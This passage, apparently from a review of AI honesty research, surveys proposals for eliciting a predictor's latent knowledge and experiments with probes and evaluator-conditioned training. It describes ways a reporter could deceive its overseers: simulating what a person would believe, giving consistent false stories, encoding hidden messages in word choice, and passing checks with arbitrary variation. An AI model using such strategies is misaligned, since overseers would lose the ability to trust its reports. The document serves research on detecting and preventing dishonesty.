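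Preferring fast reporters is more promising. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator can reuse that result, while the simulator has to infer it again from the footage. But if people's reasoning in the training cases is easy to imitate, imitating it takes a fixed amount of computation, while the translator may have to search a predictor with 10¹³ variables. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive because a training set with sufficiently hard problems might give the translator a lasting advantage, though they leave open how to construct one.

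A variant uses the order in which the predictor works things out. The predictor normally has to determine what happens to the diamond before it can predict the footage, so one could penalise a reporter for waiting until the footage is ready. But a robber might first rig the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and only later decide whether to steal it. The predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out whether the diamond is safe, so a reporter penalised for waiting can answer "safe" early.

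A third proposal is to require a reporter's answers to be consistent across cases. Suppose a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera in two nearly identical thefts, and the picture tears in one of them. A human simulator reports only the theft with the torn picture, which would look odd to anyone who compared the two answers. But a reporter could construct a false story that passes every comparison people know how to make. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a story always exists and may take little computation to find, though they call their argument far from conclusive.

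The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses further ideas from a contest that drew 197 proposals. In one, a second network acts as a bottleneck by compressing the predictor's state into a short message, which is enough to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the footage. This is meant to deprive the reporter of the details it needs to simulate a person watching the footage. In the counterexample, the compressor runs that simulation instead and puts only the person's answers in the message. Such a message can be shorter than an honest one because it leaves out everything that means nothing to the person. The Alignment Research Center doubts that a network could always compute such a message efficiently, and thinks the bottleneck makes dishonest reporting harder.

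Another proposal rewards answers that depend on the predictor's internal state. If the footage is the same whether the diamond is safe or stolen, the human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, while the direct translator gives different ones. But a reporter can also make its answers depend on the internal state by using it as a random seed. Suppose a person who saw the footage would think there was a 90% chance that the diamond was safe. The reporter can use the state to pick a number from one to ten, then say "stolen" if it is one and "safe" otherwise. Its answers then depend on the state without expressing anything the state represents. Intervening on the state would also change some of its answers, so it matters whether they change in the right way, not just whether they change.

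Several contestants suggested ruling out arbitrary variation by rewarding answers that help a second AI system with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's state. A reporter could then hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose changing the training data to record most text as claims, such as "The register says that Ruth was born in Leeds". Only direct measurements, completed computations and proofs would count as known facts. When asked for the probability that Ruth was born in Leeds, the model would treat the register as evidence. This separates what someone would say from what is true. But a model could still learn that a factual statement means "what a measurement would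 show", which would give wrong answers if, for example, a camera had been rigged. Bengio and colleagues accept that the wider pattern of evidence has to determine what such statements mean. They describe what sorting claims from facts must achieve, but don't provide a finished method for doing it.

### Why honest translation might come naturally

Most of the counterexamples to these proposals assume that simulating a person is simpler or faster than translating the predictor's state. Optimists think the opposite is more likely. The predictor has to work out what happened anyway, so reporting it may take only a small addition, while predicting a person's answer also requires working out what the person can see and how they will interpret it. A model trained on human writing also probably represents diamonds and thefts in something like human terms, because the text it has to predict is about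 them. Christiano's impression was that a large share of machine-learning researchers optimistic about alignment expected smart enough models to generalise honestly.

A related hope is that a model that learns to answer honestly while small will stay honest as it grows. A small model may have such a simple picture of the world that translating it is the easiest way to answer. Each later improvement would then need only a small update to the translation, while switching to simulating people would take a larger change. The Alignment Research Center objects that a model might develop a completely new representation of the world alongside the old one. Translating the new representation would require a large addition all at once, so simulating a person might be easier for that part.

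Some evidence suggests that models don't simply copy a flawed teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model at about GPT-4's level on answers from a model at about GPT-2's level. The stronger model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) see this as support for the idea that a strong model can correct errors in its training when it already has the right concept. They note that the stronger model still copies some of the errors, and they expect models to learn errors that follow a simple rule, such as always agreeing with the user.

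The 2023 result may also have another explanation. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* shows that even a student with the same capacity and learning rule as its teacher can outperform it, given enough of the teacher's labels. Doing better than the teacher therefore doesn't prove that the student is reporting something it already knew.

### Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

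Researchers can imitate the problem by training a model on easy questions and testing it on hard ones whose answers they know. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. Training on one level helped much less with distant levels, whether easier or harder. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen language models on 802 problems, each corresponding to a network with at most 14 points and links in total. Every training method except plain fine-tuning also improved performance on larger problems, and reinforcement learning helped most, but scores fell as the problems grew.

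These experiments mainly measure ability. If a model gets a hard problem wrong, it may be unable to solve it, and then an honest report would be wrong too. A test of honesty needs questions where the model has information that its answer or its training labels leave out.

In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer bloggers' gender from their posts. They sampled 16 answers per post and selected 34 with persuasive arguments for the wrong gender. In 74% of these cases, a probe could read the right gender from the model's activity before the model began reasoning. They had trained the probe on the true labels, so the model may have had the information without treating it as the answer. Training models on their own wrong answers did little to make them dishonest about other subjects. A gap between the information a model represents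 and the answer it gives therefore needn't come from a general tendency to deceive.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether mentioning someone's opinion makes methods for getting true answers out of a model less accurate. One method trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger and applied it to harder tasks. Others used no labels from people. The main task was to tell right solutions to school maths problems from wrong ones. In one version, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

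The methods did worse on statements by politicians and other public figures, which had separate labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Nearly all the methods sorted these statements more by political leaning than by correctness when the prompt was about whether they were correct. Their confidence was also about as high on political opinions, which have no right answer, as on the maths.

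In another task, the methods had to distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones. The probe trained on number comparisons ranked a malicious sequence as less safe than a safe one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model and 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Guessing gives 50%. When at least 99% of the unlabelled commands were safe, the probe on the larger model did better than any method that learned from those commands. So training on easy questions sometimes transfers well, at least in a large model.

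Canavan and colleagues used prompts and probes without fine-tuning the models, so their results don't show which reporter further training would produce. The character's opinion is also only a stand-in for the beliefs of the people who label the data. But the results weaken one part of the optimists' case, since truth was not always the easiest distinction to find with these methods.

Training a model on correct labels can fail to make it more honest if the labels contradict what it believes. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models trained to admit when an earlier answer was false became more honest about other things, including hidden objectives. But some of the training questions were so hard that the models consistently got them wrong. On these questions, training the models to make admissions that matched the truth largely removed the wider benefit, while training them to make admissions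 that matched their own beliefs restored much of it. If a model's best guess is that Ruth was born in Leeds, teaching it to call that answer false trains it to contradict its own beliefs, even if she was born in York. For questions that nobody can check, developers would need some other way to find out what the model believes.

Harris and colleagues tested another idea from the prize contest: train a model on evaluators of varying quality, then ask it for the answer a better evaluator would want. They trained a small language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing, where s measured how easily the evaluator could be swayed. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and a label in each prompt gave its level. In the test, the label described an evaluator who could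 not be swayed at all, a kind the model had never encountered.

With this label, the models agreed with 21.6% of the wrong sums, compared with 47.9% for models trained without labels and 47.6% for models trained with shuffled ones. The 21.6% is an average over nine runs, of which six learned to follow the label and three did not. In a second experiment, every training article had a political slant and a label describing it. When asked for unbiased writing, models trained with these labels gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for models trained without them. The original model, which had never trained on the slanted articles, did so 82.0% of the time.

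The addition experiment involved less extrapolation than it may seem. Whenever s was below 1, contradicting a wrong sum already earned more than agreeing with it, so the training data included evaluators who rewarded the truth. The Alignment Research Center worried that a model might learn how answers depend on the evaluator and then predict what a better evaluator would say, rather than report what it knows. The experiment can't distinguish this from honest reporting because the strictest evaluator is always right about one-digit sums. The two would give different answers only on a question that the strictest evaluator gets wrong.
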